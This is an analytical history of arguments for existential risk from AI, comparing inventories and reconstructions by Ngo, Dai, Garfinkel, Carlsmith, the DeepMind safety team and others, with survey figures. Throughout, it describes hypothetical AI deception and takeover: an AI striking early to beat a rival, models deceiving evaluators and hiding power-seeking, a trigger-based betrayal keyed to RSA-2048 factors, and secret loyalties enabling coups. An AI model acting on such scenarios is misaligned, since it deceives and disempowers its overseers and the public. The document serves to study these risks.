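How complete the inventories were depends on whether the goal was to cover everything in print at the time, to record who believed each argument and how strongly, or to include what people would later consider important.

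### What was already in print

A reader of Ngo's post thought it should have linked to earlier writing. Ngo replied that he couldn't think of any obvious omissions, and the reader then named some, including a paper by Kaj Sotala on "disjunctive" AI risk.

*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala 2018) summarizes that paper. In it, Sotala complained that most discussion assumed a single story, in which a superintelligent system escapes from its makers and takes over. People who focus on that story may miss others, and critics can fairly object that it has too many specific details. Sotala instead built scenarios by combining answers to several questions, such as how many AI systems there are, where their capability comes from and how they become free to act. For example, an AI might escape, its owners might release it to make money, or it might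 officially only advise a company whose staff no longer dare to ignore it.

Two of Sotala's ideas have no entry in any of the five inventories. One is that an AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to be dangerous if it has a "crucial capability", such as skill at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. The other is that an AI might turn on people while it is still weak, to avoid being overtaken by a rival AI. Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of success if it acts now. In a year its chance would be 50 percent if no rival had acted first, but a rival is 95 percent likely to do so and ruin the plan. Waiting then gives it a chance of 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent, so acting now is better.

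In the dispute about early warning, Garfinkel and Adamczewski expected gradual progress to expose clumsy attempts at deception before AIs became expert at it. Sotala's argument gives another reason to expect failed attempts, but those failures could themselves be catastrophic. Sotala defined a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning serious worldwide damage and at least ten million deaths. An AI with that much power could fail to take over and still cause a disaster that leaves the world less able to deal with the next AI.

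Some catalogues were much longer. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* described several dozen scenarios and sorted them by how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause the disaster. The scenarios included computer viruses with some AI abilities, which could turn hardware across the world against people, and a benevolent AI that runs the world for a long time and then halts because of a technical or philosophical fault. Turchin and Denkenberger called some risks "orphaned" because someone had once written about them but researchers had stopped discussing them, perhaps only because other risks were more fashionable. They also deliberately left out some scenarios to avoid giving terrorists ideas.

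The publication dates matter for two later works that are often considered gaps in the inventories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* on 11 February 2019, a few weeks after Ngo's post. They argued that by dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, analysts had looked only at the last step before a harm. A "structural" perspective also considers how technology changes people's incentives. For example, European trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but some historians think the railways helped cause the First World War because their interlocking schedules forced countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

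Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

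*A shift in arguments for AI risk* covers two structural risks, war and value erosion, and Adamczewski thanked Zwetsloot for help with the draft. The inventories lack the general idea of structural risk and its practical consequence, that changing one developer's behaviour may make no difference. A reader told Cottier and Shah that their map dealt only with accidents. One of the two agreed that misuse and structural risks deserved similar work, but said the scope was partly a matter of personal interest and that there seemed to be too little literature to map. The reader replied that people neglect these risks partly because writers say "existential risk from AI" when they mean only accidents. This seems right, and it makes the gap self-perpetuating, because mapmakers leave out a subject that few people write about, and the omission keeps the literature small.

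Critch and Krueger finished *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* in June 2020. By then every inventory except Garfinkel's interview was out, and Garfinkel had recorded that months earlier, so only Dai's list, which was still growing, could have covered the report. The others could have covered its central idea, which was older. Critch and Krueger distinguished between one person delegating to one AI system and many people delegating to many systems. They argued that solving the one-to-one case could cause harm, because companies would immediately release many such systems, each serving somebody different, before anyone understood how the systems would interact. William Saunders had suggested this problem for Dai's list in 2019, noting that Critch had talked about it, and Dai added it that June.

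The report also describes an economy that no longer needs people. Autonomous companies take over finance and manufacturing, then mining and forestry, until they can supply one another with everything they need. People then have nothing to offer in trade, so they can't influence what the companies do. The companies' waste and use of resources could make the planet uninhabitable, even though no particular person or group built the system.

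Critch and Krueger had a better method than Dai for making part of their catalogue complete. They considered AI that people could not stop and would not survive, and asked a series of questions about how it came into use:

1. Did no single team build it? If so, the problem is a lack of coordination.
2. If one team did, did the team fail to see how powerful it was?
3. If they saw that, did they fail to see that it was misaligned?
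4. If they saw that too, did it come into use against their wishes?
5. If not, they released it voluntarily.

Every disaster must fall under one of these five headings, so the classification cannot miss any. But the headings are too broad to show what the specific disasters are. Critch and Krueger did not claim to cover all the social conditions, such as development races, that make such disasters more likely.

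Extreme suffering is the clearest omission. Max Daniel had already written about "s-risks", or risks of astronomical suffering, in 2017. Dai's list has several relevant entries, including mind crime and extortion, but Ngo mentioned only that people's values might drift until they wanted their enemies to suffer, and the other inventories contain almost nothing on the subject. Among the longer catalogues, Turchin and Denkenberger explicitly set s-risks aside, and Critch and Krueger limited their report to extinction. Most of this literature treats extinction or permanent loss of control as the worst outcome, which leaves little room for futures that could be worse than extinction.

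By this test, the inventories covered misaligned AI well and everything else unevenly. Only Dai aimed for a complete list, so the gaps in the other inventories are a smaller fault, except where a title or summary gave the subject as "AI risk" and the text covered only part of it.

### Who held which argument

The inventories name many people who proposed or criticised an argument, but they contain no figures on how many researchers believed each argument. Cottier and Shah wrote that a large proportion of the community had supported a discontinuity in some form, and that this proportion had apparently fallen a good deal. They did not know whether this was because people had changed their minds or because new people had joined.

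Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, collected the first useful numbers. In August 2020 they sent an online survey to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied, a response rate of 56 percent. They asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and to divide the probability between five scenarios and "other":

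- **"Superintelligence":** a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking AI:** Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
- **Easily measured goals:** Part I of the same post.
- **War:** AI makes a war between humans more likely or more destructive.
- **Misuse:** somebody deliberately uses AI to cause harm outside such a war.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 percent for "other". (Medians need not add up to 100.) The means were higher, at 15 to 18 percent for the five and 25 percent for "other", because a few people gave very high answers. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70 percent or more.

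Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar averages. Nearly two-thirds gave 10 percent or less to each of at least three options. Answers were on average 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. If respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different answer, that distance would have been about 28 points, so the field was perhaps halfway to complete polarisation. Respondents were also unsure of their answers. On a scale from 0, for random answers, to 6, for the confidence one has in a fair die, their median confidence was 2.

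In the survey, 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. That fits Adamczewski's account, in which the field had changed its reasons, better than the view that only the emphasis had changed. But Clarke and colleagues pointed out that people may have raised their estimates for other disasters that could happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible. Someone who gives the superintelligence scenario 5 percent and all the others together 5 percent attributes half the risk to superintelligence. If they later raise the others to 15 percent, its share falls to a quarter, though they think it just as dangerous as before.

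Misaligned AI was still the largest single concern. The median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined 50 percent. The other half went to subjects the inventories covered less.

The "other" option tests the inventories' coverage most directly, because its high share, 20 percent, shows that researchers thought the best-known scenarios left out a lot. Most of the alternatives they described had no public write-up. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin later reviewed all the descriptions, which included fragile automated infrastructure, gradual erosion of values and institutions, and unsupervised AI bureaucracies. Some of these would fit under headings in Dai's list or under Christiano's gradual scenarios, so the high share partly reflects how narrowly the survey had defined its five options.

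Clarke and colleagues also defined a catastrophe due to AI broadly, as one that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader noticed that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented if someone had built one. Clarke's team had intended to include such cases but admitted that respondents may not have realised this. They also acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped to some extent, and advised people to treat the results only as rough indications.

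Even a perfect version of this survey would not quite have answered Adamczewski's question about which arguments motivated people. Someone may consider war the likeliest disaster and still work on alignment because they see no way to prevent a war. The survey also covered only people already working on safety or governance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that data were still missing on which arguments AI experts in general find most plausible. The 2025 survey found that many experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. Ignorance may explain their lack of concern, but people who find a risk implausible also have less reason to read about it.

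### What later writers worried about

Later catalogues are an imperfect check because they show what writers came to consider important, not what has gone wrong. They are also not independent of the earlier work. Krueger, for example, co-wrote both the 2020 report with Critch and one of the main papers of 2025.

Dan Hendrycks and co-authors (2023) traced catastrophic risk to four sources: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Ngo and Adamczewski had covered malicious use, Dai had named races in the first entry on the list, and every inventory dealt with rogue AI. The inventories hardly discuss organisational risk, which comes from companies with a poor safety culture, weak security or staff who mistake more capable AI for safer AI. The Uber crash had been a clear case of it.

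Hendrycks and co-authors also emphasised how the sources of risk combine. For example, a race might lead a company to spend less on security, and someone might then steal a model and use it to attack people. If a list assigned each disaster to one cause, this one would go under races, organisations or misuse, and the connection between them would be lost. The arrows in Cottier and Shah's map could have shown that connection, but the map left out all three subjects.

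In 2024 AI Impacts published ten arguments that AI is an existential risk. The inventories already contained versions of nearly all of them, and the argument from large impacts has the name Ngo gave it. The main addition is expert opinion, the argument that people should worry because many well-informed people do. Garfinkel had used the same kind of evidence for the opposite purpose in 2018, citing AI researchers' doubts about the classic argument. Expert opinion can shift from one side to the other without anyone discovering anything new about AI, so this argument adds little for a reader who can judge the other nine directly.

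*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, fight, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to serve them, even if no AI system ever seeks power. Garfinkel's "bad attractor state", Adamczewski's value erosion and Critch and Krueger's machine economy already contained much of this argument. Garfinkel's version included the fear that democracy depends on the value of human labour. Kulveit and colleagues added an account of how the losses reinforce one another. For example, people who have lost economic power find it harder to get help from the state, and a state that no longer depends on them has less reason to protect their place in the economy.

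The inventories covered coups less well. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) asked how a few people, such as a head of state or the leaders of an AI company, could use AI to seize power without the many soldiers and officials a coup usually needs. Leaders might openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or keep the most powerful systems from everyone else. Ngo had warned of a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow in part of one bullet point, and in June 2019 Dai had added one line about the concentration of power among the people who oversee AI. Neither explained how a small group would gain that power, which anyone trying to prevent it needs to know.

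In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) made a broader case for looking beyond misalignment. He argued that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it gives people, whether or not it escapes their control. Anyone who understands nature deeply enough to cure diseases can also find ways to cause them, and AI would make such knowledge easy to get. His example of who might misuse it is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, and tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people but had limited success, and Nielsen fears that ASI would make such groups far more competent.

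Access matters so much because the chance that someone tries to destroy the world rises with the number of people who could. Suppose each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. With ten such people, the chance that at least one tries is about 0.001 percent a year. With a million, it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent.

Nielsen said that the point was not new, and Ngo's misuse argument had drawn on the same idea, Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Kokotajlo added it to Dai's list under that name in August 2021. The inventories lack the conclusion Nielsen drew from it, that much alignment work makes things worse by speeding progress towards dangerous capabilities. Garfinkel had taken the view that progress on alignment limits how soon useful, highly capable systems can appear. This supplied a premise for Nielsen's conclusion, since it implies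 that better alignment methods would bring such systems sooner. Critch and Krueger came closer in 2020, when they warned that better alignment methods might make competing developers more willing to release their systems.

Nielsen thought the best objection was that people have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose, and could do so again by controlling virus-making equipment, screening orders for genetic material and using AI to help with both. Nielsen accepted that this would work for a while, but doubted that institutions could keep up if capability rose abruptly, and expected AI to bring a "major discontinuity" in what one individual can do. Adamczewski had thought that the argument from misuse does not crucially rely on a discontinuity, but Nielsen's version partly does, because its reply to this objection depends on change coming too fast for people to adapt.

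## How later versions of the argument used the inventories

Nielsen's conclusion about alignment work follows from a premise that Garfinkel had already stated, but this doesn't show that Nielsen got it from Garfinkel. People who think about the same technology often arrive at the same argument. Unless a writer says where an idea came from, cites the earlier text or thanks its author, readers can tell only that the two arguments are similar. Even a citation doesn't always show influence, because people also cite work they disagree with.

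Most of the later texts that might have used the inventories rebuild the case for AI risk from stated premises, without relying on an intelligence explosion. The best-documented example is by someone who also wrote one of the inventories.

### Ngo's second species argument

In 2020 Richard Ngo published *AGI safety from first principles*. He also added a note to the top of his 2019 list, saying that his views had shifted significantly. He now saw four of its arguments (maximisers, target loading, prosaic alignment and the strong version of large impacts) as facets of one core argument, and he no longer really thought of the human safety problem as an AI safety problem. Because Ngo wrote this himself, the influence is certain.

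Ngo called the core argument the second species argument: people will lose control of their future if they build agents that are more intelligent than they are and have different goals. Ngo did not say which old argument each of its four premises came from, so the matches in this table come from comparing the two texts.

| Premise in 2020 | Closest arguments on the 2019 list | What changed |
|---|---|---|
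| People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans | Large impacts, strong version | Ngo defined intelligence as skill at using general cognitive abilities to understand the world |
| These AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals | Maximisers | The reason is now how training shapes AI, not theorems about expected utility |
| Their goals will by default differ from what people want | Target loading, maximisers | The strong version of large impacts had left this premise unstated |
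| Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future | Large impacts, maximisers, prosaic alignment | The outcome depends on the speed of progress, the transparency of AI systems, limits on their use and human cooperation |

Ngo was most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second, that the AIs would be agents with large-scale goals. He worried that his arguments about goals relied too much on comparing AI with humans, though he saw no clear way to avoid the comparison.

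Ngo's case for large-scale goals is that training rewards goal-directed behaviour in many environments, and that the resulting goals sometimes grow in scope. He explained this in an exchange with Ben Garfinkel, who had read a draft, and later published much of the discussion of the draft as *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. His example was a person trained to want to become the most important person in their tribe. When they learn that there are a million tribes, they might still care only about their own, or they might want to be the most important person they know of anywhere.

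Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that the argument required such large goals. He argued that the Europeans who conquered the Americas did not place enormous value on cheaper cotton. They had complete power over people they cared little about, so a small gain was enough to motivate them. Similarly, factory farms exist because people would rather pay $4 than $7 for a pound of beef. Ngo agreed and planned to reformulate the draft, but the published summary still refers to large-scale goals.

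### What the merger lost

The 2019 list gave several arguments for the same conclusion, so a reader who rejected one could still accept another. The second species argument needs all four of its premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, for all four. Drexler's model of AI services, which Ngo had thought would only somewhat weaken the prosaic alignment argument, threatens the second species argument as a whole.

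The merger also included only part of the prosaic alignment argument. Ngo kept the outcome in which misaligned agents take control, but left out the slow decline in which no AI sets out to do so. That decline, Christiano's "going out with a whimper" scenario, closely resembles the prosaic alignment argument of 2019. In his conclusion, Ngo placed it outside the second species argument and classed it as a structural change, like AI shifting the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity or concentrating economic power. He was inclined to give such arguments little credence until someone had explored them much more thoroughly.

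Ngo's note gives no reason for dropping the human safety problem, but the published comments suggest one. William MacAskill objected that "human goals" doesn't refer to anything, because the world would look very different under a kind and altruistic permanent ruler than under Mao. He also raised a concern close to the human safety problem. He found it terrifying to imagine most past generations using powerful machines to control the future, and doubted that people today had much better morals. Ngo replied that he needed only a minimal standard, on which AI goals are misaligned if the vast majority of people would not want them fulfilled. He acknowledged that this standard left open whether existing governments are also misaligned, but considered it enough for the simplest compelling version of the argument.

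The minimal standard makes the argument easier to defend, because people who disagree about ethics can still agree that they don't want to lose the atmosphere. It also leaves out Wei Dai's earlier question of what happens if AI does exactly what its owners want and the owners are wrong.

### How far Ngo answered Garfinkel

Garfinkel had objected that even if most possible goals favour seizing resources, this might not show much about the systems developers will build. Ngo already agreed with him on this. Buck Shlegeris expected Omohundro's argument about basic drives to work for any agent that maximises a utility function. He changed his mind after Garfinkel replied that a utility function can fit nearly any behaviour and repeated his point about aeroplane windows, this time using the example of cars that lack a working steering wheel.

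Matthew Graves, another commenter, defended a weaker version by comparing the drives to aerodynamics, which doesn't limit which planes people can build but does limit which ones stay in the air. An AI that works well might therefore tend to have such drives. Ngo thought this depended on how people train it:

- If many agents compete in a simulated world, training almost definitely favours agents that pursue goals.
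- If a system learns language, then mathematics, then other ways of processing information, the pressure may be very weak.
- If a single agent gets rewards for building interesting things, it could go either way.

This answers Garfinkel in the way he asked, by looking at the process that produces AI systems. It also makes the argument depend on a forecast about training methods.

Ngo did less to address Garfinkel's doubts about treating intelligence as a single scale. Skills tend to go together in people, so one number describes human intelligence fairly well, but an AI system may have a very different mix. For this reason Garfinkel doubted that there would be a distinct takeoff period. The published comments contain no reply. Ngo did defend the single scale later, in Daniel Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He cited a parody paper, with Garfinkel as lead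 author, which claims that machines can never be larger than humans because size has several dimensions. The parody counters the idea that a quality with many dimensions can't be compared at all, but it doesn't answer Garfinkel's narrower point about takeoff.

Ngo also claimed in the draft that companies and governments would have strong short-term incentives to ignore the lack of safety guarantees. Garfinkel was unsure, because a single death in the Uber crash seemed to have slowed work on self-driving cars, although ordinary crashes killed about 30,000 Americans a year. The US Air Force had also been slow to adopt drones, despite their obvious usefulness, because they disrupted the organisation. Ngo again published the objection without answering it.

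Garfinkel was optimistic mainly because he expected gradual progress to give people early warning. In the interview with Filan, Ngo agreed that there would be a noticeable ramp-up before AGI, but thought people might still respond too late if it lasted only a couple of years. He pointed out that governments took decades to take global warming seriously, and that attitudes to the coronavirus took months or years to shift.

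Garfinkel had also suggested training AI in conditions designed to expose a wrong goal. Commenters on Ngo's draft discussed an example that shows a limit of this remedy. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose prime factors nobody could find. Suppose an AI behaves well until it sees those factors, then turns on people. Its trainers can simulate an unguarded reward button but not this trigger, because they don't know the factors either. Graves pointed out that they might instead fool the AI by tampering with its arithmetic or short-term memory, but doubted that they would know how. Paul Christiano hoped that developers could train models against rare catastrophic failures, including by simulating apparent opportunities to betray people.

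Whether people could influence the outcome remained an open question. MacAskill thought few people would dispute that AI systems will eventually run the world and that the result probably won't be what today's readers want. He argued that the controversial questions for anyone choosing between causes are whether this will happen quickly and within our lifetimes, and whether people can change the outcome in a lasting way. Ngo said he was defending only the first claim, and did not want to rely on a takeoff lasting less than a month. He conceded that he should probably argue that people can change the goals of the first AGIs and that doing so would have long-term influence. MacAskill noted, as Garfinkel had, that such influence is easiest to believe in if one AI quickly takes charge. Dropping the assumption of a sudden takeover makes the second species argument more plausible as a forecast,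 but also removes the simplest reason to think anyone can affect the result.

In a footnote to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo warned against claiming that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1 percent. If the chance were that low, he thought, the field's concepts probably contained basic confusions that people should clear up before doing other safety work. Garfinkel's estimate went that low, and he still favoured the work. The footnote doesn't name Garfinkel, so there is no documented connection between their conflicting views.

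### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy wrote a longer reconstruction the following year. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
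2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great harm, say more than $1 trillion in damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
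6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith said he focused less than some other writers on very rapid escalation, recursive self-improvement and one actor dominating the world. He also avoided relying on utility functions. He distinguished five kinds of takeoff: one that is very fast, one that breaks with the earlier trend, one that leaves a single actor far ahead, one driven by AI feedback loops, and one in which a particular system repeatedly improves itself. He thought each could make a difference but assumed none of them. To show that humans could lose power without a single AI dominating, he pointed out that chimpanzees have little power over their future even though no one human rules the world.

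This looks very much like an answer to Tom Adamczewski, who had asked which steps of the classic argument need a discontinuity. But Carlsmith cited him for a different reason, naming him in a footnote with Garfinkel and Ngo as people who thought the arguments for AI risk had shifted or drifted. Carlsmith saw some of this in places, but for him and others he knew, the basic idea had been fairly constant: advanced agents would be very powerful, and with the wrong objectives they might have reason to disempower people.

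Garfinkel's influence on Carlsmith's report is much clearer. Carlsmith listed the July 2020 interview among the objections and reframings he aimed to answer, along with work by Drexler, Shah and others. Garfinkel's name appears in at least a dozen of the report's footnotes, several of which concern the structure of the argument.

In discussing the second premise, for example, Carlsmith considered reasons why people might automate the economy mostly without planning agents. He said he drew heavily on a list in an unpublished document by Garfinkel. Tasks such as translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need agents, specialised systems often work better, and the dangers of agents might push developers towards other designs. Carlsmith still expected agents to be useful for many tasks, and thought training might produce them even where other designs were possible. He also allowed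 that many simpler systems could together make up one planning agent, which partly answers Drexler.

Carlsmith made another concession in his third premise. He believed he had heard the example of the house-cleaning robot from Garfinkel, and he accepted its lesson that nobody can sell such robots at a profit while they have the wrong objectives. He therefore limited the argument to systems that look useful enough to deploy, largely through the phrase "superficially attractive to deploy."

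To show why people might deploy something dangerous, Carlsmith imagined scientists engineering chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans. In the laboratory, the chimps design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. Everyone knows they would seize power in some circumstances. But a pandemic is raging, a rival country is gaining strength, and whoever refuses the chimps' help falls behind. Garfinkel had doubted that anyone would release a system they knew to be murderous, but Carlsmith's chimps are extremely useful and their danger is uncertain, so some people will accept the risk. He also noted that many people have risked their lives for glory, victory or a cause.

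The example assumes that rivals will use the chimps if cautious people refuse. Carlsmith acknowledged that competition does not always lead people to take such risks. Drug companies gain a lot by being first, but markets, regulation and legal liability help keep them from competing by lowering safety standards.

### An answer on early warning

Carlsmith used a stocktake most directly when he quoted a passage from Garfinkel's interview about the hope of early warning. Carlsmith agreed that weaker systems would probably provide what he called warning shots, but he gave three reasons they might not be enough.

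His first reason was that noticing a problem is different from solving it. If developers penalise an AI whenever they catch it lying, they may teach it to tell only lies they won't detect. His second was that more capable systems are better at predicting which behaviour people will catch, so warnings could become rarer even if nobody has fixed the underlying problem. Developers might conclude that the early failures came from a lack of intelligence. His third reason was that some people would go ahead anyway, because they thought the risk was small or the reward worth it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse in 2021.

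The second reason is the strongest, because it applies even if AI progresses slowly. Carlsmith suggested that an AI may need much the same understanding to see the benefits of power as to avoid getting caught seeking it. The period of clumsy, visible power-seeking could then be very short or never happen. The commenter Ofer had made nearly the same point to Garfinkel in 2020, but Carlsmith did not credit Ofer, so the similarity does not establish influence. The climate comparison is weaker, as Carlsmith partly conceded. An AI failure might do immediate harm that people could easily trace to its source, making it harder to ignore.

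Many of these debts to Garfinkel are to private documents and conversations rather than his published talk or interview. Garfinkel had complained that people trusted unseen private documents, and by 2021 one of his own was helping to fill the gaps in the argument. Carlsmith's report made that document's contents public, which is much of what Garfinkel had asked for.

### DeepMind's review and Dai's list

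By late 2022, researchers had enough reconstructions of the argument to review them. *Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and six colleagues, 2022) compared published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe and listed the strengths and weaknesses of each. A companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, sorted the accounts and described a scenario that members of DeepMind's AGI safety team all found plausible.

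The post sorts the accounts by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. One cause is specification gaming, in which people give bad feedback on the training data itself. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations training did not cover. The path is either a misaligned system that seeks power or a complicated interaction between many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

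Five of the accounts combined both causes with a power-seeking system, including Carlsmith's report, the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* and a 2022 paper by Ngo. The DeepMind team's own scenario does too. In it, developers scale up deep learning and fine-tune the models with human feedback. A model learns to plan towards a goal that nobody intended, and hides this because it seeks power. Important people fail to understand the warnings. The team concluded that alignment researchers might agree more than their disputes suggested.

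That agreement arises partly because the review concentrated on the most popular writings in which the main source of risk was technical, rather than people making poor decisions about how to use AI. Researchers in the 2021 survey had attributed much of the risk to causes other than misaligned AI. The review therefore shows agreement only about how misaligned AI would go wrong.

*Clarifying AI X-risk* links to Wei Dai's list only in a remark that there are other plausible paths to catastrophe, which the paper sets aside. Its two technical causes resemble Dai's entries on wrongly learned goals and on systems that stop being safe in new conditions, but there is no sign that the categories came from his list.

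The page for Dai's list, *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, records about 45 incoming links, more than half of them from comments under other people's posts. One comment is under a draft of Carlsmith's report and another is under Katja Grace's 2022 counterarguments, but neither post is recorded as linking to the list. Carlsmith's bibliography also leaves out both the list and Cottier and Shah's map. Readers brought Dai's list into these discussions, and the evidence doesn't show that Carlsmith or Grace built anything from it. An obvious alternative source for Grace is her own work in 2014, when she was analysing the argument in detail for her reading group.

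Garfinkel's objections shaped a reconstruction and Dai's list did not, probably for two reasons. Garfinkel objected to particular steps, so writers could see what to revise, whereas Dai's list of 35 dangers mostly gave them more to worry about. Garfinkel also read Ngo's and Carlsmith's drafts.

The review's criticisms resemble Garfinkel's too. *Threat Model Literature Review* faults Carlsmith for not explaining how developers would arrive at such dangerous systems, and for saying little about whether the systems would seek power by default. Garfinkel had made the same complaint about the classic argument with his comparison to aeroplane windows. The newer accounts in the review try to supply the missing process:

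- **Ajeya Cotra** imagined a company that trains one model, called Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of tasks. Alex learns that it is a model in training and that deceiving its evaluators can earn a higher score. It behaves well while people are in control and stops when their control slips.
- **Ngo** described three phases in his 2022 paper. A model learns to plan towards goals, then comes to understand its own situation, and finally carries its goals into settings that people can't supervise.
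- **Shah** compared training to a very large search through possible programs. The search favours programs that predict the results of their plans and choose the best one, because such planning helps with almost any difficult task.

These accounts are easier to test and to refute than the classic argument, because each includes a claim about what training should produce. The review notes that Ngo gave no clear reason why the phases should come in that order, and that some of his details could become outdated if machine learning developed differently. The June 2023 post *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* calls the classification inadequate, on the grounds that the technical causes in some of the accounts needed finer distinctions.

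### What the reconstructions set aside

Ngo, Carlsmith and the DeepMind team each said they covered only part of the subject. Ngo added that AI would probably be transformative even if the second species argument were wrong, so people should still try to reduce other harms. This amounts to the weak version of his earlier argument from large impacts, which he kept as a fallback.

The later versions all left out misuse. Carlsmith mentioned AI that empowers the wrong people only to exclude it. He focused on power-seeking AI mainly because he saw other failures as passive. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it. This is a good reason to worry less about ordinary accidents, but not to leave out misuse, because a dictator or a terrorist group with powerful AI would also resist correction. Nielsen's essay and the work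 on AI-enabled coups later addressed these dangers.

War has a small part in Carlsmith's argument. He counted military rivalry among the pressures that lead people to deploy unsafe systems, but he did not treat war as a catastrophe in its own right. Adamczewski had listed war separately, and so did the 2021 survey.

Carlsmith's fifth premise still includes lock-in, through the word "permanently", but only when AI systems are in control. His argument does not cover permanent control by a few people, or the slow pressure on institutions that Kulveit and colleagues described in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

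Part of the human safety problem also appears in Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith did not assume that humans should always keep power, and thought that sharing it with AI systems might eventually be right. But he wanted people to choose this deliberately, once they were mature enough to understand the stakes. Dai's list likewise includes the risk of ethical disasters before people reach moral maturity. Carlsmith cited nothing by Dai, so this too is only a resemblance. Dai kept working on the problem, but it is not part of the main argument made by Ngo, Carlsmith or the DeepMind team.

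### The search for a representative argument

In 2019 Adamczewski asked people in the field to say which arguments actually motivated them. On 15 December 2023, someone asked on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, "What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?" ("X-risk" means existential risk.) The question links to *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, and three days later a commenter linked to *Clarifying AI X-risk*.

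People still had to ask almost five years after Adamczewski wrote, which suggests that his request had gone largely unmet. The reconstructions had made individual arguments much clearer, but they didn't show how many people relied on each one. Carlsmith said that his version of the argument had motivated much of the concern about misaligned AI. He was well placed to judge this, but he gave no count and cautioned that the people he talked to most about these issues were heavily selected for being worried about them.

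*Clarifying AI X-risk* comes closer to what Adamczewski wanted, because it reports what a named group of researchers found plausible. But the team asked which scenario would be most likely if misaligned AI caused a catastrophe. Someone could give the same answer while thinking such a catastrophe was very unlikely, or while working on AI mainly because they feared a dictatorship.

AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* takes another approach, collecting claims from Carlsmith's report, the DeepMind team's work, a later argument by Grace and other sources. Some of its entries are steps in an argument, and others are items from lists of safety problems. Such a map can show where writers make similar claims, but someone would still have to ask a researcher which of those claims they would have to abandon before changing jobs.
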